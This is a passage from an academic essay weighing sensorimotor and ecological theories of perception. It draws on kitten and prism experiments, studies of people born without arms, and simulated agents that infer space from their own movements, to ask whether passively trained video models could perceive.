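On the ecological view, a film from a moving camera may contain what a perceiver needs to tell rigid things from flexible ones, or near things from far ones. If two learners receive identical frames, it should not matter that one of them steered the camera. Steering still matters because it determines what the camera records, and no learner can discover from a film what lay behind a wall that the camera never passed. Ecological psychologists might still hesitate to call the film-trained learner a perceiver. As Mossio and Taraborelli explain, these psychologists also tie perception to action, by which they mean an animal's pursuit of its goals, whichever muscles it uses.

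The sensorimotor view predicts that a learner that moves will differ from one that only has recordings, even if both receive the same frames. Suppose a box on a bare table appears to turn, showing its left side. The viewer may have walked round it, turned it by hand or watched somebody else turn it. If nothing else is in view, the three films could be identical, and a learner that has only the films must group them together. For the learner that moved, the three cases differ in how motor commands relate to sensory input. The view also predicts that adding a new effector can change a system's categories even if its sensor stream stays the same.

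Mossio and Taraborelli cite experiments in which people judged the same display differently depending on whether and how they moved themselves. They also accept that the evidence for ecological invariants is strong. The two theories could merge if ecological psychologists counted motor commands as information and sensorimotor theorists accepted that some judgments don't depend on them. But the merged theory would fit any result, and so predict nothing, unless it specified in advance when motor commands matter.

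Some of these predictions concern categories, which an experimenter can test by finding out what a system treats as the same. Others concern conscious experience. In their reply to critics, O'Regan and Noë accept that everyday pattern recognition may work by matching input against stored knowledge, with no motor component, but they think the sensory quality of experience does need the body. They contrast seeing a book on the table with merely knowing that a book is in the next room. Moving the eyes or head changes the input from the book on the table, and a sudden change in that book grabs the viewer's attention. They call these features "bodiliness" and "grabbiness", and the book in the next room has neither.

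A model reading a stored video has no bodiliness, because nothing it does alters the frames. On this account it would lack the sensory quality of seeing however well it classified the objects in the video, so its accuracy at naming them would not be evidence for or against the theory. The account of shape leaves some room for passive models, because the distortions that make up a shape include those that occur when the object moves relative to the viewer, and a film can show many of these.

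In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) makes the stronger claim that a perceiver without sensorimotor knowledge has sensations but does not perceive things as being any particular way. He calls this condition *experiential blindness*. He rejects the comparison of seeing to photography, in which moving the camera is only a preliminary to taking the picture. One of his cases is S.B., who gained his sight through surgery. When S.B. first saw the surgeon, he saw only a blur, and he understood that it was a face because a voice came from it. Noë grants that S.B.'s sensations may themselves have been abnormal, and relies more on people who wear distorting goggles. If this stronger claim is right, a passive model should fail at categories too, since it could not perceive even a box as rectangular.

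### Objections from people who see without acting

Depending on where it occurs, brain damage can impair vision for recognising things or vision for handling them while sparing the other. A patient called D.F. could not judge the width of a block by eye, but when she reached for it, her finger and thumb opened to the right distance. People with the opposite disorder, optic ataxia, can describe where an object is and how it is tilted but fumble when they try to grasp it. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale concluded that conscious vision and the vision that guides action run along separate pathways. Critics of the sensorimotor theory took this to show that it ties seeing too closely to action.

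Noë replies, in a later work quoted in *Action-based Theories of Perception*, that seeing requires understanding how movement affects the senses, not the skill of reaching for things. The entry adds that action and conscious vision are not as separate as the objection assumes. Noë's reply answers the objection but narrows what the theory can explain. A perceiver could know exactly how the look of a staircase would change with every step without knowing whether its legs could climb it. Sensorimotor contingencies may explain how a body groups things by their response to its movements, but they do not explain how it groups them by what it can do with them, which is the subject of Gibson's theory.

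Jesse Prinz, a philosopher, disputes the evidence that perception needs self-produced movement. In one experiment, kittens that rode passively in a gondola later stepped over the edge of an apparent drop. Prinz suggests that they may have seen the depth but had too little experience of walking on edges to know what it meant for them. A similar dispute concerns devices that turn a camera's picture into vibrations on a blind person's back. In early experiments, users came to perceive objects in front of them only if they controlled the camera. Noë and Susan Hurley concluded that users have to learn the new contingencies by moving. *Action-based Theories of Perception* suggests instead that people who can't tell how the camera is moving can't extract anything about the scene from the vibrations. If so, a reliable record of the camera's movements might work as well as control over them, and it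 would be much easier to give a model.

Ned Block, another philosopher, argued that the theory implies experience in things that have none. In O'Regan and Noë's account of the argument, someone who was both paralysed and almost blind would have such simple sensorimotor contingencies that a programmer could put them all into a laptop, yet the laptop would plainly not share the person's experience. O'Regan and Noë answer that a program listing the contingencies does not have practical mastery of them, and that it is hard to see how a machine without a body could have it. The laptop also lacks thought, attention and the person's other senses, through which the person could feel the heat of a glowing object as it approached.

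Block also objected that, on the sensorimotor theory, any two systems with the same relations between input and output must have the same experience. A counterexample is two people in reversing goggles, one who has adapted to them and one who has just put them on. Every movement has the same effect on the input for both people, but only the one who has adapted has mastered these effects.

Paralysis is a simpler apparent counterexample, since people who can't move can still see. Noë points out that most paralysed people can move their eyes, and often their head, and that they still understand how movement would change their view. An image held perfectly still on the retina fades, so some eye movement may be necessary for sight anyway. O'Regan and Noë say more generally that a perceiver needs to know how movements affect the input but does not need to be moving, and that a paralysed person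 can see if they once had some control over what they saw.

### Whether practical knowledge lets a passive model in

The reply about paralysis seems to exclude passively trained models, which never had control over their input. The missile example is harder to reconcile with a requirement of past control, because the guidance system need not have learned from its own flights. It would still have mastered the laws of tracking if its engineers had written in every rule. If it does not matter how the missile acquired its mastery, it is not obvious why it should matter for any other system.

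Two other critics, Veijo Virsu and Simo Vanni, gave a different reason to weaken the condition. In a commentary on O'Regan and Noë, they argued that movement helped to form the visual system, both in evolution and in the individual's development, but that the system can work without movement once it has formed. If the movements of an animal's ancestors can shape its vision, then vision can depend partly on movements the animal did not make itself. A model trained on head-camera video is partly similar, because it learns from the movements of whoever wore the camera.

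The video model V-JEPA 2 can serve as a test case because its engineers trained it first on video, without an effector, and then on a robot arm's recorded actions. After the video training it could not issue commands, so it had no f in the formula and lacked practical mastery in the sense that the answer to Block requires. The training on recorded actions was also passive, but it gave the system mastery by the missile standard, because the system could then predict what each command would do and use the predictions to pick things up. The missile standard therefore excludes a model for lacking an effector, but not merely for being trained passively.

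The system was also trained on far less robot data than video, which suggests that it learned much of g from the video and needed the robot recordings mainly to learn f. The amounts alone can't prove this, since one can't tell from them how well the system would have done without the video.

This verdict assumes that "practical knowledge" is a skill, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, rather than knowledge of facts. Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, doubts that the theory consistently treats it that way. O'Regan and Noë describe the knowledge behind seeing a stationary object as knowledge that the image would shift one way if the eyes moved left and the other way if they moved right, which reads like a fact. A video model could learn such facts about cameras, and a language model could learn them from a textbook. Passive models have the required knowledge if facts are enough, and Block's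 laptop could have it too, but a model with no effector lacks it if the knowledge has to be a skill.

Hutto also objects to O'Regan and Noë's remark that a broken missile has a kind of "ineffectual mastery". One could equally say that it has perfectly mastered whatever other contingencies its faulty behaviour fits. Calling it broken requires an independent standard of what it is for. This is easy to find for a machine, because its makers gave it a purpose. The purpose of V-JEPA 2's video training was to predict missing patches, and a model can be very good at that without mastering the effects of any movement of its own. Hutto proposes dropping the talk of mastery and keeping the claim that each sense gets its character from the way it responds to objects.

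Noë also argues that a wholly inert perceiver is impossible. He imagines a person who is deaf and blind, has no sense of movement or posture and cannot act, but still has normal feeling in the skin. Noë doubts that this person would feel warmth on their thigh, or anywhere in particular, if someone pressed a warm spoon against it. He thinks that without movement they could not even locate a sensation on their own body.

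This probably underestimates what passive input can teach. A spoon sliding along the thigh would stimulate neighbouring points one after another, no matter who held it. From enough strokes, a learner could work out which points are adjacent and so map the skin. But the learner could not learn from this map where the leg was in the room or how to move it away from the spoon.

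## Animals and people who could not make the movements themselves

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the kitten gondola experiment that Prinz and the sensorimotor theorists interpret so differently. They wanted two kittens to receive much the same visual input while only one produced it by walking.

### One kitten walks and the other rides

The experiment used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, and then spent three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair wore a harness and could walk around a central post. Bars and chains transmitted its movements to a gondola carrying the other kitten, so when the walker turned, the rider turned too. The rider could move its eyes, head and paws, but it could not move the gondola with its legs. The other two pairs followed the same routine but had already seen a lit room while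 held still.

After an average of about 30 hours in the drum, the walkers blinked at approaching objects and stretched out their forepaws when an experimenter lowered them toward a table. They also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one half and a drop beneath the other. The riders neither blinked nor stretched out their paws, and they stepped onto the two sides of the cliff about equally often. Yet their pupils reacted to light, their eyes followed moving objects, and they put their paws on a table when its edge touched them. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the riders passed the tests too.

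All the tests the riders failed required a movement, so Prinz could be right that they saw the drop without knowing what it meant for them. In 1970 Hein, Held and Gower compared the two eyes of each kitten. One eye was open while the kitten walked about, and the other was open while it rode. Afterwards the kittens could guide their movements with the first eye but not the second. They had strong legs and knew about edges, so neither weakness nor inexperience with edges can explain the result. They may still have seen depth with both eyes and linked only one eye to walking.

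That link seems to be specific to the limb as well as the eye. In 1967 Hein and Held reported on kittens that had walked freely while wearing collars that hid their legs. These kittens stretched their paws toward an approaching surface, but when the surface was a row of prongs with gaps between them, they hit the prongs only by chance. Seeing a surface was enough to make them reach, but they needed experience of seeing their paws to aim. In a later progress report, Hein added that kittens can't learn to guide a forelimb by sight until they can guide their walking by sight, and suspected that eye movements provide an innate starting point for this sequence. The riders could move their eyes, so they may have had that starting point and lacked only the later steps.

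The riders' experience also differed from the walkers' in ways that have little to do with motor commands. A kitten that can't affect where it goes may stop paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues later argued that attention was the important factor, because kittens that could not walk about still learned to avoid the deep side if they had interesting moving things to watch. A rider could also learn, falsely, that its leg movements are unrelated to what it sees, because for three hours a day its legs moved without changing the view and the view changed while its legs were still. A model trained on film has neither problem, since it is trained to predict every clip it receives and makes no movements that could teach it this false lesson.

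### Prisms and the source of the correction

Experiments on adults allow a finer comparison because adults can report what they see and adapt within minutes. A prism in front of the eyes shifts the whole view sideways. With a shift of 11°, a hand 50 cm away appears about 10 cm from its true position, and people miss what they reach for by a similar distance until they adapt.

In 1958 Held and Hein had people watch one of their hands through a prism for a few minutes. Depending on the condition, people swung the forearm from side to side themselves, an experimenter moved it for them, or it lay still. Before and afterwards, they marked the positions of targets without seeing the hand they marked with. Their marks shifted to correct for the prism only when they had moved the arm themselves. In 1961 Held and Joseph Bossom found a similar contrast between people wearing prisms who walked about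 and those who were pushed in a wheelchair.

Held concluded that the brain adapts by comparing an efference copy with the change in input that follows the movement. Other researchers soon produced adaptation without such movement. Hans Wallach and colleagues (1963) asked people to stand still and look down through prisms at their own legs. Ian Howard and colleagues (1965) moved a rod that seemed to be heading to one side of people's faces but touched them on the mouth. In both experiments, people adapted to a discrepancy that their own motor commands had not produced.

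A little algebra shows why this should be possible. Let h be the true direction of the hand, δ the prism's shift and s the direction in which the hand appears, so that s = h + δ. If p is the direction the person feels through the joints and muscles, and c is the direction they expect from the motor command, then with accurate senses and accurate commands

s − p = δ and s − c = δ

Either comparison is enough to detect the shift, and the first works no matter who moved the hand. In Howard's experiment, touch on the mouth replaced p.

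Robert Welch, who reviewed this work in 1978, favoured the view that people adapt when they have enough information, from any source, about the distortion. Held's passive participants may have had too little information, because they saw a hand against a plain background and people sense the position of an arm less precisely when somebody else moves it. On this view, moving oneself is a good way to get the information but not the only way, which fits the ecological prediction better than the sensorimotor one. However, the participants had already spent decades moving their own arms, so they were correcting a link between sight and movement that the kittens had yet to form.

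A film of the hand contains only s, so a learner can't recover δ from it. A hand straight ahead filmed through an 11° prism looks the same as a hand 11° to the side filmed without one. A film with a record of the joint angles would also contain p, and a model could learn the correction without issuing a command.

### Recognising what arms do without having arms

Watching someone make a movement activates parts of the viewer's brain that control that movement. Some neuroscientists concluded that people understand an action by internally imitating it, a process they call *motor simulation*. Like the sensorimotor theory, this idea makes perception depend on the perceiver's own body, though it is a different claim. If it is right, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with their arms.

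Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. Across eight experiments, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as people with typical arms, with some variation between individuals. Most people see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, unless that would put it in a position awkward for a real arm. Researchers had treated this pattern as a sign of motor simulation, but the participants without typical arms showed it too. Their perception therefore made an action-relative distinction, between comfortable and awkward arm positions, even though they had never had typical arms.

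In 2016 the five participants had also watched films in which dots marked an actor's main joints and everything else was black. Relative to the controls, three of them recognised fewer arm actions than leg actions, but two did slightly better on arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza took those two as proof that vision alone can cope even with such poor displays. A later reanalysis showed that about 30% of typical people had a larger advantage for arm actions than these two did, so motor experience may still help people recognise actions in such displays.

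Vannuscorps and Caramazza therefore added three more people and reported the results for all eight, with 27 controls, in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). One experiment used clear films of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. Participants saw 14 versions of each film, from the shortest to the longest, and tried to name the action after each one. Their score was the earliest version from which their answers stayed correct. The median was 4.3 steps for the group without typical arms and 4.7 for the controls, or roughly 0.9 seconds of film in both cases.

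Results were different for the moving dots. The table leaves out the eighth participant, who also lacked typical legs and did worse than the controls on both kinds of action.

| Median number recognised, out of 20 | Seven people without typical arms | 27 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Arm actions shown as dots | 10 | 14 |
| Leg actions shown as dots | 18 | 17 |

The difficulty was therefore with actions that use the missing limbs. It also depended on the format, since both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video. The evidence is strongest for the gap between arm and leg actions. Comparing all eight participants with the controls on arm actions alone gave a Bayes factor of only 1.6, meaning the data were 1.6 times as likely if the group had a deficit as if it had none.

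Vannuscorps and Caramazza now propose that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored visual description. When the match fails, a viewer with arms can covertly copy the movement. This keeps the movement in memory a little longer and may bring to mind an action the viewer knows how to perform. Other work they cite supports the claim about memory by showing that people born without upper limbs are worse at remembering a hand posture, even for a few seconds.

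People born without arms may have developed unusually good vision to compensate, in which case they would reveal little about how other people recognise actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza answer this objection with the case of J.R., a patient whose brain gradually lost tissue in areas that control movement. Over three years J.R. became worse at performing actions but stayed as fast and accurate as controls at recognising them. However, J.R. could draw on a lifetime of performing actions, and the people born without arms did not have a deteriorating brain. Neither case is conclusive alone, but dismissing both would require two separate explanations.

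Research on faces suggests the same. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) reports that people who have been unable to move their faces since birth can recognise other people's expressions as efficiently as anyone else. It presents this as proof that such recognition is possible, but notes that two participants may have developed unusually efficient vision. The thesis *Clarifying the contribution of motor simulation to speech perception and action recognition* draws a similar conclusion about lip-reading as well, based on typical facial movements seen under clear conditions. Poor viewing conditions, which gave the people without arms trouble, would be a harder test.

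### Brains that group hands with tools

People could name things accurately but arrive at the answer in an unusual way, and brain scans can help to check for this. Earlier studies had found an area of the visual cortex that responds strongly to pictures of both hands and tools. In 2017, Ella Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested whether this overlap comes from using tools by hand. They scanned people born without hands as they looked at hands, feet, tools and large objects such as tables. Four of the five had the usual overlap, according to the Harvard Gazette (2017).

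Striem-Amit suggests in Medical Xpress (2017) that if this organisation needs no sensorimotor experience, it may need no experience of any kind. The study cannot show this, because its participants had watched other people use tools all their lives. Vannuscorps, Wurm and colleagues note in *Large-scale organization of the hand action observation network* that people blind from birth also have nearly typical brain responses to hands and tools, but blind people have used tools with their hands. Each group had either visual or motor experience of tool use, and one kind may be enough. Striem-Amit would like to scan relatives of people born without hands, because these relatives have often watched someone use tools with their feet but have not done it themselves.

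Vannuscorps and colleagues also scanned five people born without typical upper limbs and seven controls while they watched others open and close doors and bins. They trained a program to tell opening from closing using brain activity for one kind of object, then tested it on the other. It did better than chance in both groups, in largely the same regions. It also worked when trained on hand actions and tested on foot actions, so some of these regions group actions by what they achieve. The only sign that experience mattered was a small area where hand actions were harder to tell apart in the people without hands, and it appeared only under a lenient statistical threshold.

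They attribute the organisation mainly to genes. In their view, evolution prepared the brain for hands, tools and actions, whereas an area for letters develops only in people who learn to read. Even if this is right, the participants still had experience of relevant actions. All five used their feet for many tasks that other people do by hand, and they had opened doors in their own way.

For *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands* (2020), Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues scanned the brains of four people born without hands as they reached for and grasped an object with a foot, and of controls as they did so with a hand. None of them could see the object or the moving limb. Responses in the primary sensorimotor cortex, which controls particular muscles and receives sensation from the body, depended on which body part moved. Several areas that help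 to plan movement responded more to reaching than to grasping, whether people used a hand or a foot. Along one strip of the left premotor cortex, a region just in front of the primary motor cortex, responses gradually shifted from depending on the body part to depending on the type of action.

Florencia Martinez Addiego, Liu and colleagues extended this to tool use in 2025. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* describes the same division between body parts in the primary cortex and types of action in higher areas. It was found both in people born without hands and in controls who used tools with their hands or feet. Watching tool use seems to draw on similar groupings. In *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part*, Moon, Martinez-Addiego and colleagues (2025) showed films of simple and complex tool use to seven people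 born without hands and 18 controls. In both groups, parts of the brain distinguished simple from complex use whether the actor used a hand or a foot.

These findings complicate the claim that the participants lacked the relevant experience. They had grasped things, though never with a typical hand, and their brains seem to represent grasping in much the same places as other people's do. Vannuscorps and Caramazza argue that viewers can call up their own way of doing an action only after recognising it, so foot movements can't explain how the participants recognise a hand movement. This is reasonable for the moment of recognition, but it doesn't rule out that years of opening doors with a foot helped them learn what counts as opening a door.

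### Telling a left hand from a right

The clearest opposing evidence comes from a task in which people judge whether a photographed hand is a left or a right. Most people take longer when the posture would be hard to adopt, which suggests that they imagine moving their own hand into place. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes D.C., a man born without upper limbs who has no phantom sensations of them. He was as fast and accurate as the controls, and he too slowed down for awkward postures. A posture's awkwardness predicted his response times better than its visual familiarity did.

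Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, gave a harder version to larger groups: 17 people born with one hand, 16 who had lost a hand or arm, mostly as adults, and 21 with two hands. The people born with one hand made more errors on pictures of the hand they had than on pictures of the one they lacked. On difficult postures, they were slower than the amputees and slower than the other two groups combined, but not significantly slower than the two-handed group alone.

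The odd pattern of errors seems to come from how people guess. All three groups were equally good at telling the two hands apart, but those born with one hand tended to answer "the missing hand" when unsure. Maimon-Mor and colleagues reproduced this with a simulation in which a two-handed person compares the picture with both hands at once, while a one-handed person compares it with one and answers "the other" if time runs out. They manually adjusted the simulation to fit the group averages, so it shows only that the explanation could work.

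The results from the amputees are harder to explain by vision. Many amputees still feel that they can move the missing hand. Those who could tap its fingers against its thumb faster also judged the photographs faster. The rank correlation was about 0.7, though its size is uncertain with only 15 people, and it held after allowing for their speed with the remaining hand. The age at which they lost the hand made no clear difference. A phantom hand can't be seen, so the link probably depends on motor control.

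Funk, Shiffrar and Brugger (2005), in *Hand movement observation by individuals born without hands*, compared two people born without arms, one with phantom arms and one without. Both watched pictures of arms in alternating positions, which give an impression of movement. Funk and colleagues concluded that having phantoms constrained how the movement looked. Someone born without a limb may therefore have some internal counterpart of it. None of the eight people in the 2023 study had ever had phantom sensations, so that explanation does not apply to them.

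On balance, a person can learn to recognise other people's arm movements without ever making them, but having the limb helps when the image is poor, and control over a hand seems to affect how quickly people judge difficult postures. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021) explains that normal performance in people without a limb shows that simulating its movement is not necessary for a task, but not that people who have the limb never use simulation.

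### From a missing limb to a missing body

The result most favourable to passively trained models is that people without arms could distinguish comfortable from awkward arm positions. Lacking a body part does not by itself prevent a perceiver from forming categories that depend on what that part can do. A video model's lack of arms would therefore not be enough to explain a failure to recognise someone playing a guitar.

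These cases do not show that a model with no effector could learn as much. People born without arms turn their eyes and heads, and most of those in these studies walked and handled objects with their feet. Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2018), in *Plasticity based on compensatory effector use*, found that the brain's association areas, which lie beyond the primary sensory and motor areas, reorganise around the body parts these people use instead of hands. People born without arms also have brains that evolved in animals with forelimbs, and they grow up among people who tell them what an action is for and respond to what they do. A model trained on recordings has none of these, because even if the recordings include conversations about actions, nobody in them responds to the model.

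No experiment on people can remove all of these advantages at once, so we can't learn from the human results which of them are necessary. What the success of a person without hands implies for a model depends on how people come to group hands with tools. If the grouping is evolved, a model would have to find it in its data. If people learn it by watching, a model has a similar opportunity, since recordings of people show many hands holding tools.

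The moving-dot results suggest a more specific test for models. The participants had never seen such displays, and those without typical arms had no arm movements of their own to draw on when visual matching failed. A model without a body should likewise do well on clear video and lose accuracy in an unfamiliar format. Training the model on dots could remove the problem, so a fair test would need a format absent from its training. Even then, a loss of accuracy would be ambiguous, because networks often do worse on unfamiliar pictures for reasons unrelated to bodies.

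The kittens are a better comparison for steering a body by sight. V-JEPA 2 could not control a robot arm until it had trained on recordings of one, just as the riders could not guide their paws until they had walked about freely for two days. But the riders had to move their own legs during those two days, while V-JEPA 2 learned from commands that somebody else had chosen. Nobody can test whether a kitten could learn this way too, because there is no way to give it another kitten's motor commands.

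## A simulated agent that works out space from its own movements

A programmer can take a single movement away from a simulated animal and leave everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with a kitten. In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, Alexander Terekhov and Kevin O'Regan (2016) used simulated agents to ask how an agent could arrive at the idea of space starting with only numbers from its sensors. They found that the idea it arrives at depends on which movements it can make.

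The starting point is a question the French mathematician Henri Poincaré raised in *Science and Hypothesis* (1905): how could someone who knew no geometry tell that an object had moved, rather than changed in some other way? Suppose a red ball slides a metre to the right. The image on the viewer's retina changes, but the viewer can restore it by stepping a metre to the right. If the ball turns blue instead, no step will bring the red image back. A *compensable change* is a change in the world that a perceiver can cancel by moving. Poincaré proposed that people learn to distinguish changes of position from other changes by finding out which ones they can cancel.

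### Matching readings before and after a jolt

Terekhov and O'Regan explain their method with an agent that has one light sensor. A muscle slides this sensor along a track inside the agent's body, and a second sensor gives a reading that depends on the light sensor's position. The agent has no information about what either sensor measures, and equal changes in the position reading need not correspond to equal distances along the track.

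In an invented example, the light sensor can stop at five places 1 cm apart, where the position readings are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The agent scans a scene by visiting all five places and storing the light reading at each. Something then jolts its whole body 1 cm to the right, and it scans again. The table shows its light readings in two unrelated scenes.

| Position reading | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
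| Scene A, before the jolt | 70 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Scene A, after the jolt | 30 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Scene B, before the jolt | 40 | 90 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Scene B, after the jolt | 90 | 10 | 65 | 35 | 85 |

In scene A, the light reading of 30 occurred at position reading 1 before the jolt and occurs at 0 afterwards. Likewise, the 80 has gone from 4 to 1, the 50 from 9 to 4 and the 20 from 16 to 9. The agent stores these pairs as a function, φ, which links each old position reading to the new one that gives the same light:

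φ(1) = 0, φ(4) = 1, φ(9) = 4, φ(16) = 9

Position reading 0 has no partner because that part of the scene is now out of reach. Scene B has different light readings throughout, but matching them gives the same four pairs.

To see why, write r(x) for the position reading at place x on the track, and L(x) for the light there before the jolt. After a jolt of distance d, a sensor at place x′ faces the part of the scene that used to be at x′ + d, so it reads L(x′ + d). If no two parts of the scene look alike, this equals L(x) only when x′ = x − d. Therefore

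φ(r(x)) = r(x − d)

The function φ depends only on the jolt and on how the position sensor works, not on the scene, L, so the same φ describes a given jolt in every scene. Terekhov and O'Regan regard φ as the agent's own version of what physicists call a rigid displacement, which is also the same whatever is displaced.

The function also corrects the distorted position readings. The readings 0 and 1 are one unit apart and 9 and 16 are seven units apart, but the same φ links both pairs, so the agent can treat the two distances as equal. In *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2014) simulated a one-dimensional world and gave an agent two light cells and a very uneven position sensor. The agent learned functions for 191 displacements and used them to rescale its position readings. The rescaled readings closely matched the true positions of the light cells.

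### Eight position sensors and nine light sensors

The agent in the main simulation is a square tray with a small retina that slides around inside it. The retina carries nine light sensors in random places. Eight position sensors, scattered unevenly over the tray, respond more strongly the closer the centre of the retina is to them. The agent therefore receives eight numbers about the retina's position, although the retina can move in only two dimensions.

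Terekhov and O'Regan placed the agent among 200 point lights. It scanned them from 40,401 retina positions, jumped to a new spot and scanned again, then paired any two positions at which all nine light readings agreed to within 0.005. Requiring all nine to agree made chance matches rare, since a single light sensor would often have found the same brightness in two places. The jumps ended on a grid of 91 by 91 points, and the agent learned one function for each of the 8,281 points.

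Every change in these training scenes was a rigid displacement, but an agent could identify rigid displacements for itself by keeping only functions with enough pairs. In pilot runs, Terekhov and O'Regan also let the scene stretch after it shifted. The resulting functions contained less than 3% as many pairs as those from rigid displacements, and they differed from scene to scene.

In one test of the agent's functions, a ring of lights shifted, and then a ring, square, triangle or star shifted from a different starting point. The agent compared the functions for the two shifts and matched displacements that were physically the same, even though the light readings had changed in quite different ways.

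In another test, the agent jumped while a ring of lights kept its shape, stretched, or shrank by up to 50% in one direction. The agent looked for a function that would account for the new readings, and if none fitted well, it classed the surroundings as changed. It could detect the change even when the readings from a stretched ring were closer to the original readings than those from an unchanged ring after a jump.

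The last test concerned relative position. The agent made one direct jump, went back, and then travelled to the same spot or near it in two, three or four hops. It combined the functions for the hops by applying them in turn. In the example with five places, applying φ twice takes 16 to 9 and then to 4, which is correct for a jolt of 2 cm. The agent recognised paths that ended at the same place. In an earlier version of the work, *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2013) report that the agent became less precise with more hops because small errors added up. They replaced the scene for every path, so the agent could not have recognised the destination by its appearance.

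These tests show that the agent's judgments followed the physical displacement, not the look of the scene. They do not give a meaningful success rate, because Terekhov and O'Regan set the threshold for "same" so that the agent would accept 90% of nearly identical displacements.

### A retina that can shift but not turn

If a square of lights slides to the left, the retina can slide after it and recover all nine light readings. If the square turns by 30°, the retina can't follow because it has no motor for turning, so the agent finds no φ for the change. The agent would treat position as spatial but group orientation with properties such as shape and colour. It would treat a picture hanging crooked as a different picture, where a person would see the same picture slightly out of place. Terekhov and O'Regan derive this result from their definitions but did not test it, since nothing in their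 simulated scenes turned.

An agent could also count more kinds of change as displacements than humans do. If it could stretch its retina, and its body or the things around it often stretched too, it would count stretching as a kind of movement. A rubber sheet pulled evenly in all directions would then seem to the agent to be changing position.

These cases make one prediction of the sensorimotor theory precise. Adding a motor that turns the retina would move orientation from one group to the other, even if the light sensors and scenes stayed the same. The cross ratio would be the same with or without the motor.

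Besides the right motor, the agent needs surroundings that change in a matching way. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) simulated a jointed arm with a simple eye at its tip. The eye could turn, but the object it faced could only slide, so no change in the object matched a turn of the eye. The program found arm positions that compensated for 648 of about 4,000 object positions, all with the eye at the same orientation, so the agent's space left out orientation. The simulation illustrates the argument but hardly tests it, because the program saved computing time by calculating each compensating position from the object's true displacement and requiring the orientation to stay the same.

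An earlier paper by the same group, *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2015), used a similar arm but grouped together all the motor commands that gave identical light readings. The groups formed a plane for the eye's position combined with a circle for its orientation. The method didn't require any object to move, but it includes everything an agent can vary about its sensor, spatial or not. An agent that could also adjust its eye's sensitivity would get another dimension for that.

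### Counting the dimensions the body and the world share

Compensable changes can also be used to count the dimensions of space. In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) showed that a simulated organism could do this without knowing how its inputs and outputs were wired. In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues then applied the idea to a virtual rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. They scrambled its 90 sensor signals into 300 numbers and controlled its movements through another 300 scrambled numbers.

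The program first made small random movements while the surroundings stayed still, and found that the sensory input could change in 14 independent ways. It then kept the head still while nine light sources moved, and found 27 independent ways, three for each source. If the two sets had nothing in common, they would total 41. The program found only 35, so six kinds of change could come from either the head or the surroundings. Those six are the ways a rigid body can move in three-dimensional space, along three directions and around three axes.

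The 14 included control over how much light entered each eye. This did not count toward the six, because the light sources moved but never grew brighter or dimmer. Laflaquière and colleagues point out that an agent able to adjust its sensors' sensitivity would find an extra "spatial" dimension if the brightness of its surroundings also changed. By the same reasoning, the rat would have counted seven dimensions if all nine lights had sometimes dimmed together, because it would have treated the room darkening as the same kind of change as the room sliding to the left.

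An agent can also miss a dimension of space. If its arm can move only in a plane, an object that comes toward it out of that plane will seem to change state instead of position. Laflaquière and colleagues compare this to how people see a rotating four-dimensional cube as a solid that keeps changing shape. They consider the reduced space adequate for the agent because it cannot act in the missing direction.

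### Space made of pitch

The definition of φ doesn't require real space. Terekhov and O'Regan describe an agent that can't move and senses only sound. It has a single hair cell, which vibrates most strongly when a sound matches the cell's natural frequency. The agent scans a note or chord by stiffening or loosening the cell's attachment, which changes that frequency.

Suppose a chord moves up from 200 and 300 Hz to 240 and 360 Hz. The agent recovers its earlier readings by tuning the cell 1.2 times higher at every point of the scan. The same adjustment works for a chord that moves from 400 and 500 Hz to 480 and 600 Hz, so the same φ describes this transposition for any chord. For this agent, transposing a chord is a displacement, the musical scale is the unchanging medium in which chords move, and the interval between two chords is their relative position. Terekhov and O'Regan suggest that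 a piece of music would be to this agent roughly what a silent film is to people.

Whether these categories are body-foreign depends on the case. The agent that cannot turn singles out sliding movements, and people can single out the same ones by sliding a camera along a rail. But the agent lacks the human grouping of turns with slides. The sound agent's categories are also partly familiar. People can't retune their ears at will, so they can't cancel a transposition by moving, as the agent can. But they do hear a transposed tune as the same tune, and a singer can follow it up or down. The sound agent's use of pitch as the place where things are is foreign to us.

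The agent with adjustable sensitivity is a stronger candidate. If it grouped dimming with sliding because it can cancel both, that category would come from its controls rather than ours. People can squint against bright light, but squinting only crudely undoes a change in lighting, and they do not experience dimming as movement.

### Learning the same structure by prediction

Terekhov and O'Regan designed their algorithm by hand to find φ. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2018), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, asked whether a neural network would find similar structure if it only learned to predict. Their simulated arm had three segments and ten distance sensors at its tip. One network turned the arm's joint positions into three numbers. A second network predicted the next sensor readings from the current readings and the three numbers for both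 the current and next positions. The training did not reward the networks for making the three numbers resemble a map.

The result depended on when the room moved relative to the arm.

| When the room moved | What the three numbers captured |
|---|---|
| Partway through each step from one arm position to the next | No spatial structure |
| Never | Which positions are neighbours, but with distorted distances |
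| Only between batches of steps | Neighbours and distances |

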